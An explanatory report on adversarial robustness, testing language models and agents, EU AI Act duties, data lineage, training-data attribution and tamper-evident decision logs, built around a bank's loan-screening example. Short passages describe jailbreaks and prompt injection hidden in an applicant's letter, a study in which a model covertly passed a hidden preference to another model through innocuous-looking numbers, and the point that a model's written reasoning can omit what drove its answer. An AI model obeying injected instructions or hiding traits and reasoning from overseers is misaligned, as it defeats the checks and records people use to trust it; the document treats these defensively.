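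Their experiments suggest that training falls short in carrying robustness over to new images. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 44%. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap. On photographs of house numbers, it helped one robust training method raise clean accuracy from about 92% to 94% and robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. The best ordinary network still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

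This reply is strong for photographs but weak for loans, because two applicants can submit identical files and one will repay while the other defaults. The classes therefore overlap even without an attacker. The bank's task is closer to the one Tsipras and colleagues built, at least where its system relies on many weak features that applicants can easily change.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute much of the loss in accuracy to a shortage of data. They argue that people are both robust and accurate classifiers, because they can't see the usual changes to an image. (Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.) Adversarial training forces a model to fit fine detail around each example, which can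 distort its predictions elsewhere when examples are scarce. On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

They reduced the cost further with *robust self-training*. An ordinary model first labels a large number of unlabelled images, and the developers then train a robust model on these as well as on the original data. With 500,000 extra images, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

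| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Making a model robust lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images, and by 4.6 points with them when the comparison is an ordinary model that also had them. The extra data therefore removed a good part of the trade-off, but not all of it. The effect on accuracy also depends on the type of image change the model is trained to withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained models to withstand rotated and shifted images, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

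The evidence on how the amount of training data affects this loss of accuracy is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and started to reduce it as the training set grew. Sanderson and colleagues summarise the literature in the same way. Raghunathan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but both results may be right. They cite a proof by Min and co-authors that, against a weak attacker, the loss of accuracy can first grow with more data and then shrink to zero. Against a strong enough attacker, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

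### What robust models cost now

RobustBench lists an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. The most robust entry scores 93.68% and 73.71%, but it is a larger network. A fairer comparison is a 2023 model that has the same design as the undefended one and was trained with additional, artificially generated images. It scores 92.44% and 67.31%. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points below the undefended network's, a much smaller drop than the 7.9 points for adversarial training in 2020. Another entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and scores 95.19% and 69.71%. It beats the undefended network on both measures, but it is much bigger, and an ordinary network of that size might be even more accurate on clean images.

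Those are some of the best results. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each of the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with an ordinary model and calculated the average loss of accuracy. CIFAR-100 in the table is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test and attacker's limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost against a matched design | Exact matches only |
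|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also reports much larger gaps, up to 29 points on average, when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any design. These gaps overstate the accuracy lost to robustness, because part of the difference comes from the robust models' weaker designs. The matched comparison is better, but for about half the models Bunzel had to substitute a related design, which is why the last column matters. Only two of the 186 robust models beat their matched ordinary model, each by 0.4 points.

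The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. RobustBench measured the clean accuracy of one undefended design at 94.78%, but Bunzel uses 96.0% for the same design. By Bunzel's figure, the 2023 model above lost 3.6 percentage points instead of 2.3.

The averages also include old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024 and covers only images, so it can't show how much accuracy the newest systems lose. Robust image classifiers lose much less accuracy than they used to, but they still lose some, particularly when there are many classes.

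Whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. The 2023 model gains 67.3 points of accuracy on attacked inputs and loses 2.3 on ordinary ones. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers alter more than about 3.4% of inputs. At Bunzel's average for the same test, the threshold would be about 12%, assuming that undefended models always fail under attack. If the bank's system had the 2023 model's figures, robust training would start to reduce total mistakes at about 20 attacks among the day's 600 applications. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally serious, but a fraudster will ask for the largest loan he can get, which lowers the threshold. A system that is easy to fool also attracts more fraudsters.

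### Measuring language models and agents

Text has no good equivalent of the pixel distance between two images. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, whereas a complete rewrite may preserve it. Testers of language models therefore define the permitted changes differently from testers of image models.

A test of robustness to noise can use changes that should not affect the answer, such as typing errors or, in an example from Raghunathan and colleagues, synonyms. If the bank used a language model to read applications, it could submit each letter in five wordings and count how often the wording changes the decision.

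When testing against deliberate attacks, testers usually drop the requirement that the change to the input be small. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get a model to break its rules and may write anything to do so. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an applicant's letter. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. When the system is an agent that can send messages or move files, testers put it in a simulated environment and check what it did, because its written answer may look harmless.

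An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also depends on which attacks were used. Two suppliers may both report 1%, one after replaying a published list of attacks and the other after paying specialists to spend a month adapting theirs to the system. Only the second figure would reassure the bank much, and even that doesn't guarantee the system will resist attacks the specialists didn't find.

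Language models face a similar conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also need to measure how often the system completes ordinary tasks and how often it refuses harmless requests. At the bank, a filter that blocks every letter containing an instruction would also block a letter from an applicant who writes "please call me after six".

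### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. This requirement is one of the duties that have been postponed.

The article uses "robustness" mainly for errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers can respond with backups or fail-safe plans, such as sending files to an officer when the payroll data looks wrong. Systems that keep learning in use need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data the system later learns from. A lender's system could develop such a loop because it receives repayment data only for the people it approved. If it wrongly declines freelancers, it gets no data that would show the mistake.

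Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against tampering with training data or ready-made model components, against inputs designed to cause mistakes, and against attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 contains no minimum score and no list of permitted changes. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It also doesn't rank accuracy above robustness, so a software firm could comply whether it gives up two points of clean accuracy for better resistance to attack or makes the opposite choice, as long as each level is appropriate to the system's purpose. The bank should ask which attacks, and which limits on the attacker, were used to produce the accuracy and robustness figures in the instructions for use.

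## Tracing data from source to model output

*Data lineage* is the recorded path of data from its source, through each transformation, to the model or output that used it. If the bank's system wrongly declines freelancers, the cause may be in its training data. Investigators can use the lineage to find out which past loans the model learned from and how those records were changed before training.

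### Building a lineage graph

The common vocabulary for lineage comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a specification from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards. It has three basic terms. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

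Suppose the bank's data team prepares records of past loans and a software firm trains the screening model on them. The graph grows as follows:

1. On 1 March, the data team exports 80,000 past loans from the lending database. The exported table is an entity, R1.
2. A cleaning job removes duplicates and loans with no recorded income. The job is an activity that used R1 and a cleaning script, and it generated a clean table, T1. The script is an entity too, because a different script would have produced a different table.
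3. Another job selects 60,000 of the remaining loans for training. It used T1 and generated the training set, S1.
4. The firm's training run used S1 and the training code, and it generated the model, M1. The firm is the agent responsible for the run.
5. On 12 May, the system scores an application. This activity used M1 and the application, and it generated a decision, D1. The agent is the screening software, which acted on the bank's behalf.

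Arrows in a PROV graph point backward in time, so D1 points to the scoring, the scoring points to M1, and so on back to R1. If the data team corrects the table, the corrected version is a new entity, R2, and R1 stays in the graph. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) applies the same scheme to hospital notes and versions data, code and models separately. When a new model performs worse than the old one, the team can then check which of the three changed.

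A link in the graph does not always mean influence. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the firm's training program might open a list of branch addresses only to print a report. PROV therefore has a separate relation for derivation, but does not define a test for when one thing derives from another. The bank should treat a chain of uses as a list of what could have influenced M1.

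### Fixing each version with a hash

A *content hash* identifies a specific version of a file, which a name such as "loans_final.csv" cannot do because anyone with access can overwrite the file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same string, while changing a single digit in one loan gives a completely different one. The data team can store the hash of R1 in the graph when the cleaning job starts, then hash the file again a year later and compare the two strings.

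If the two hashes differ, the file has changed, but the change may not matter, since reordering the rows also changes the hash. If they match, the data is unchanged, including any mistakes in it. The team also has to keep the file itself, because the 80,000 loans can't be recovered from a 64-character hash. Someone who can edit the graph could replace both the file and its hash, a problem that tamper-evident logs address.

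### Querying the graph forwards and backwards

Suppose a customer proves that she repaid a loan that R1 lists as a default. To find the models that used the wrong record, the bank starts at R1 and follows the arrows in reverse. Since training M1, the firm has trained M2 only on loans to self-employed people and made M3 by updating M1 with newer loans. The query returns all three models because they all trace back to R1.

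But the customer is a salaried nurse, so her loan never entered the training set for M2. To see this, the bank needs record-level lineage, which links each row of an output table to the input rows it came from. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that stores these links between rows and uses extra metadata to infer them for single cells. With record-level lineage, the query returns only M1 and M3. If the cleaning job had dropped her loan, the query would return no models.

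The backward query starts from a model and finds the data it learned from. From M3, the arrows lead to the newer loans and to M1, and from M1 to S1, T1 and R1. If the firm forgot to record that M3 started from M1, the query would return only the newer loans, and nothing in the graph would show that the answer was incomplete.

Lineage often crosses organisations, as it does between the bank and the firm. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and traces the chart back through a graphics company to a government dataset. The newspaper, the company and the government agency each keep part of the record, and she can join the parts because all three use the same vocabulary.

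### What the tools record

Few teams write such graphs by hand. OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines a standard way for data-processing jobs to report what they read and write. MLflow, DVC and Weights & Biases track training runs and versions of data and models. Croissant, from the industry association MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a *bill of materials*, a list of the components in a software product, and both now cover models and datasets.

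| Tool | What it records | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLineage | Which job ran, when, with which version of its code, and on which tables or files | Individual rows, and the version of a table if the database does not keep versions |
| MLflow, DVC, Weights & Biases | Settings, results and versions of data and models | Cleaning steps and the choice of features |
| Croissant | A dataset's files, structure, creator and licence | Where the data came from, and which models used it |
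| SPDX, CycloneDX | The models and datasets in a product | How anyone made them, and sometimes the exact version |

Under the OpenLineage standard, a job typically sends one event when it starts and another when it finishes, and a separate program joins the events into a graph. If a cleaning job reads three tables and writes two, the program may link every input to every output, which gives six links, some of them false. An optional part of the standard can list the real links, down to single columns. The graph covers only jobs that send events, so if an analyst corrects 200 incomes in a spreadsheet, OpenLineage has no record of the change. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes sealed records for AI agents, states that OpenLineage relies on a trusted catalogue and does not make its records tamper-evident.

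Researchers disagree about how much of a model's lineage version-tracking tools record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining DVC, which ties each saved version of the code to the exact bytes of every input, with MLflow, which records the training runs. It considers this full lineage. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) objects that neither tool is built to record preprocessing steps or feature selection. Both are partly right, because if the data team does all its cleaning in a script that DVC tracks, the record includes the script, but someone still has to read the code to learn that it dropped the postcode column. Most machine-learning tools also store lineage in their own formats, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), although converters to PROV exist for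 some, including MLflow.

MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and version 1.1, released this year, can describe origins in PROV terms. But that count does not show how many of the datasets have any lineage. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, a licence and a creator, among other things, but only recommends PROV links and hashes. For a dataset that keeps growing, it advises against hashing files that are still changing and against raising the version number when only new data arrives. The bank's repayment table grows every day, so two models trained on it a month apart could be recorded with the same dataset version number even though they learned from different loans. The data team can avoid this by hashing a frozen copy for each training run, as it did with R1.

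A bill of materials is most useful when a component turns out to be bad. If researchers find a hidden flaw in a base model, the bank can search its bills for every product that uses that model. The amount of other detail in a bill depends on who writes it. SPDX's AI profile requires only two licence entries for each AI package, the declared licence and the one that the bill's author concluded applies. An official CycloneDX example links a speech model to its base model and its training set, but it identifies the training set only by a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT". If the data at that address changed, a reader could not tell which data the model had learned from. CycloneDX has a field for hashes, but the example leaves it out. Kainan and Hershman, whose company sells software for managing such records, point out that both formats describe what a product contains, not how it was produced.

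In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of recommended minimum contents for AI bills of materials, which adds to the minimum for ordinary software. The list has seven groups of elements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The French cybersecurity agency expects the list to change as AI develops (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

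### How good existing lineage is

The best evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace public datasets back to their sources by hand. In their first audit (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. The auditors found many of the missing licences in the original paper or web page, so people had lost the information as they copied and repackaged the data.

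A later audit by the same group, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), covered almost 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. The difference between these figures is not an error rate, because one is a share of datasets and the other a share of content. But they show that a developer who checks only a dataset's licence can easily miss restrictions on its sources.

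Licence restrictions also disappear after training. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets through 1.6 million models to 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

All three studies measured licences, which are only one part of lineage. Licences are probably among the easiest parts to keep, since each is a single line of text and ignoring it could lead to a lawsuit. Records of cleaning steps and exact versions probably survive no better.

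### What the EU's training summary reveals

For the largest models, the public gets much less than a lineage graph. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for:

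- the amount of data in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word)
- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type
- the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, up to the top 10% of all domains scraped (smaller companies may list fewer)
- whether the provider used licensed data, data from its users, or data generated by other models

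A newspaper can use the summary to check whether its website is among the main sources. A site missing from the list may still have been scraped, because a provider that scraped 5 million domains would list only 500,000. The summary also doesn't identify individual pages, so the newspaper can't tell whether the provider took one article or its whole archive. Neither lineage query works at this level of detail. If the newspaper retracts an article, nobody outside the provider can find out which models were trained on it.

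The template doesn't apply to a screening model trained only on the bank's own loans. That model would come under Article 10 of the AI Act, one of the postponed duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the article as requiring data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A provider would struggle to demonstrate any of this without data lineage.

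If the software firm instead builds its product on another company's language model, it must comply with the rules for high-risk systems but depends on that company for much of the evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with help from a partner bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They warn that missing information about the underlying model can stop a provider from demonstrating compliance and makes oversight harder for the deployer.

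### Matching an output to training text

Lineage shows which data went into a model, but not which of it mattered for a particular output. For language models, one approach is to search the training data for the same words. The best-known tool is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models. It works in three steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word anywhere in the training data.
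2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, judging by how rare their words are.
3. Fetch documents that contain each stretch, and put those closest in topic to the conversation first.

This takes a few seconds, even though the training data of the largest model the tool covered at release has about 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Because the index is sorted, each look-up halves the part left to search, so about 43 look-ups are enough to find any phrase. But the index takes up more than 30 terabytes, at roughly seven bytes per token, and the method requires the complete training data, which few developers release.

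A match can help check whether a model copied a passage, or find where a strange claim might have come from, but it does not show that the document caused the output. Suppose a language model writes "your income is not sufficient for the amount requested" and OLMoTrace finds the sentence in a 2014 forum post. The model might have written the same sentence without that post, because it may have learned to write such sentences from thousands of letters. The real cause may also share no words with the output, for instance if the model learned a fact from a text in another language. The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the documents as causes of an output, or as evidence that it is true.

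### Estimating the effect of one example

A causal question would be how the output would change if the developers removed an example and trained the model again. Retraining a model once for each of 60,000 loans is usually far too expensive. *Influence functions*, an older tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without any retraining:

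Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here f is the output of interest, such as one applicant's score, and Δf is its change when training example z is removed. The trained parameters are θ̂, the number of training examples is n, and the loss is L. The gradient ∇ shows how a quantity responds to small changes in each parameter. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂.

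The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term gives the direction in which the parameters would move without z. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives how far they would move, which is less where the other examples constrain them tightly. The first gradient converts this movement into a change in the score.

For example, a model with a single parameter θ might predict how many payments a borrower will miss by averaging the number that past borrowers missed. If five past borrowers missed 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 payments, the model predicts 2. With the loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the number a borrower missed, the gradient for the last borrower is 2 − 10 = −8 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing this borrower changes the prediction by −8/5 = −1.6. The true change is −2, because the other four missed no payments. The two differ because the formula is exact only for very small changes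 to the training data, and removing one of five borrowers is a large change. With 60,000 borrowers, the error would be negligible.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about 4 million terabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore approximate H for large models, as Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2023 for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output rather than its wording.

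The second problem is accuracy. The derivation assumes that training found the one best set of parameters, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang's estimates correlated well (0.86) with the results of retraining a small network, but Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that estimates for deeper networks were often wrong. Bae and colleagues (2022) suggested that this is because, in neural networks, the formula comes closer to estimating what would happen if developers adjusted the finished model to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions almost the same. That estimate may still be useful to the bank, but it isn't the effect of leaving a loan out from the start. Ilyas and Engstrom reported much more accurate estimates in 2025 with a method called MAGIC, which has to work back through the whole training run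 for each output it explains.

Chang and colleagues (2024) compared matching and influence in a model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while their influence method was better at finding the passages that affected the model's answer. The two sets of passages became more similar as models grew, but they still differed. For the nurse's wrongly recorded loan, the bank could use an influence estimate to choose which past decisions to check first. It should then retrain the model without the error and compare the decisions, which is practical for a small credit model.

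### Privacy, secrecy and broken chains

Detailed lineage is a privacy risk. A record-level graph lists whose loans trained which model, and the stored versions of each table are extra copies of personal data. Hashing the data doesn't solve this, because some fields have few possible values. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so anyone who finds the hash of one can hash them all and see which matches. To prevent this, the bank can mix a secret key into the hash and destroy the key when it no longer needs the record.

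Deletion requests conflict directly with traceability. Under the GDPR, people can have their data erased in some circumstances, but not where the law requires the bank to keep it. If the bank has to delete the nurse's loan, lineage helps, because the forward query will find the loan in R1, T1 and S1. But once the bank removes the row, the file no longer matches its hash, and nobody can fully verify what M1 learned from. The bank can at least record that it deleted a row, and when.

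What should happen to M1 itself is less clear. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. If the loan's influence has to be removed from the model, retraining without the loan is the safest way. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposed reducing the computation this takes by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With ten parts of 6,000 loans, the firm would retrain only one of the ten models, provided its lineage shows which part held the loan. But each model is trained on less data, which can lower accuracy.

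Trade secrets limit what the firm will share. It may have bought data from other lenders and not want to name them. One compromise is for the firm to give the bank the hashes and let an independent auditor see the files. The auditor can confirm that the files match the hashes, but not that the firm listed every file it used.

Some information about where data came from is lost permanently. A web page may change or disappear the day after a company scrapes it, and the scraped copy often lacks the terms that applied to the original. Removing duplicates loses more of this information. If the same article appears on 300 websites, developers usually keep one copy and delete the rest. Unless they save the other 299 addresses, the only recorded source may be a site that had no right to publish the article.

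A PROV graph can record the model that generated a piece of data as its source. The chain usually stops there because few developers disclose what that model learned from, and reading the generated data can't make up for this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had filtered the data and it never mentioned owls. The effect occurred when both models started from the same base model. An investigator would have found no cause in the numbers, but could have started from a lineage record that named the generating model and its base.

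## Recording decisions so that the record can be trusted

The bank can use data lineage to trace how it came to have the model M1. To correct the refusal D1 of 12 May, it also needs a *decision record*, which holds the inputs, versions, steps, outputs and human actions for that one decision. The applicant may not trust a record that only the bank controls, so she or an auditor needs a way to check that nobody has changed it since it was written.

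### One refusal, field by field

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read the applicant's documents, look up the lending rules, request a credit report and pass a set of figures to M1, which returns a score. This applicant earns €2,400 a month, but because of the payroll company's new file format, the figure is in the field for yearly income.

| Field | What the record of D1 contains |
|---|---|
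| Input | The application and payroll file as they arrived, and the figures passed to M1, including a yearly income of €2,400 |
| Versions | M1, the exact version of the language model, version 14 of its prompt, and the threshold of 0.50 |
| Retrieved documents | Section 4 of the lending rules, in the version of 3 April, with its hash |
| Tool calls | The request to the credit agency and its reply, and the request to M1 and its reply |
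| Output | A score of 0.31, the decision to decline, and the text of the letter |
| Human action | Officer 17 opened the summary at 14:05:10 and confirmed the refusal at 14:05:21 |
| Time | The time of every step, and a sequence number |

An ordinary application log might reduce all this to one line, such as "14:03:09, application 48213, declined, 1.8 seconds". Engineers write such logs to keep a service running, so the logs mostly record errors and response times. If the applicant complained in July, the bank could confirm from that line that it had refused her, but it could not find the wrong income, the threshold or the version of the prompt, or tell whether the officer had looked at the payroll file.

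Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that some logs contain enough to rerun a decision but too little to judge it. If a fraudulent payment skipped manual review because it scored 0.72 and the threshold was 0.75, either the score or the threshold may have been wrong. Investigators need both numbers and the company's reason for choosing that threshold for that type of payment.

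The record should also separate the language model's request from what the software did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives these separate fields, and adds others for the automatic checks that allowed an action and for the action's effects. The request might specify 24 months of credit history, for example, while a faulty tool fetches only three. If a single field covered both the request and the result, the bank could easily blame the wrong component.

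Designers disagree about whether to store the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between providers and versions, it can contain private or proprietary information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Kainan and Hershman want session logs to include it. The bank could reasonably keep the written reasoning as a clue for investigators, but it should not treat it as the reason for the refusal, because written reasoning can omit what drove an answer.

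The entry for human action has a similar weakness. Solozobov points out that a record can't show whether a reviewer exercised any judgement. The eleven-second interval suggests that officer 17 did not open the payroll file, but a longer one would not prove that she did.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had assessed it. A text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a query on the relevant field returned only the correct match. They wrote the failures and the queries themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

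### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for other high-risk uses such as credit scoring. The biometric logs must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

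Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 also doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, but Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among the checks they propose for human oversight.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The bank will hold most of the logs if the system runs on its servers, and the software firm will if it runs the system as an online service. Logs held by a third company, such as the supplier of the language model, may fall outside both duties, so the bank should ask for them in its contract.

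The Act sets a much longer period for technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years after placing the system on the market (Article 18). Suppose a provider starts selling a system for screening job applicants in January 2028, and an employer uses it to reject a candidate that March. The employer could delete the logs in September 2028 if six months suits the system's purpose, but the provider must keep the documentation until January 2038. If the candidate sued in 2029, a court could learn how the developers designed and tested the system, but perhaps not what it did with her application. Under a separate rule, banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which can require a longer period.

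*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), would narrow this gap for some systems. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires its logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so if a payroll file never arrived, the log would have to record that.

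The draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than explaining D1. The wrong income could have led to a refusal even if M1 was the version the firm sold and the bank was using it as intended.

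The draft is based on ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry for the European version, describes it as a set of common capabilities and requirements with an information model for logged events. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC provide the technical specification and CEN's standard connects it to the AI Act. In early June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and CEN's standard had just gone out for comment.

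CEN's catalogue listed May and June 2027 as the publication dates for the two European texts, about six months before the first high-risk duties start. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until then, they have to work out for themselves which events to log.

### Hash chains

A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect later changes to its entries. The simplest kind is a *hash chain*, which applies the content hashes of the previous section to a sequence of records:

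1. The first entry contains a record and, because nothing comes before it, a row of zeros.
2. The software hashes the whole first entry and puts the result in the second entry, next to the second record.
3. It hashes the second entry, including the hash inside it, and puts the result in the third. It continues in the same way for every new entry.

Suppose D1 is entry 500, and someone at the bank changes the time of the officer's confirmation from 14:05:21 to 14:16:10 so that her review looks more careful. The hash of entry 500 changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The person can correct entry 501, but that breaks the link to entry 502, so they have to recalculate every later entry as well.

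A computer can recompute the hashes for a million entries in seconds, so the chain gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log unless somebody else holds a copy of a recent hash. If the bank sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, nobody can alter an earlier entry without producing a hash that differs from the auditor's.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed the change at nine positions. It missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

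A chain is also slow to check. To verify D1, the auditor needs every entry from number 500 up to the one whose hash she holds, which could mean reading a day's worth of other customers' records.

### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* makes it possible to check one entry without seeing the others. For a log with eight entries, the software builds it as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means that two hashes are joined end to end:

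1. Hash each entry, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash these in pairs. The first pair gives h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and the others give h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. Hash the results in pairs again, which gives h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈).
4. Hash those two together. The result is the *root*, a single hash that depends on all eight entries.

The bank sends the root to the auditor. To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, it gives her the entry and three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. She hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with that to get h₁₋₄, and combines the result with h₅₋₈. If the final hash matches the root she already holds, the entry was in the log and nobody has changed it. A forger would need a different entry with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256.

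Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents on personal computers and reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for 10,000 entries. The bank could send the applicant such a proof with her own record without revealing anything readable about other customers.

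A similar short proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so the auditor can confirm each evening that the bank has only added entries.

The bank could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant. Each log would be internally consistent, so the regulator and applicant would discover the fraud only if they compared roots. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a chain nor a tree detected such a split. It became detectable only after they published the original log's roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite.

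By one estimate, publishing one root for every 100 events costs $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A blockchain is worth considering when the parties to a dispute have no third party they both trust. If the bank and its regulator already accept the same auditor or timestamping service, sending the roots there may be simpler and cheaper.

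The bank can also sign each root with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact root, so the bank can't easily claim later that somebody else produced it.

### Missing events and false entries

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the entries that reach the log. If the overnight job prints a refusal letter without calling the recorder, the log has no entry for it, but every hash and proof for the other entries is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Zhang claims completeness only for actions that pass through the system's trusted core. Someone with full administrator rights could stop that core, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

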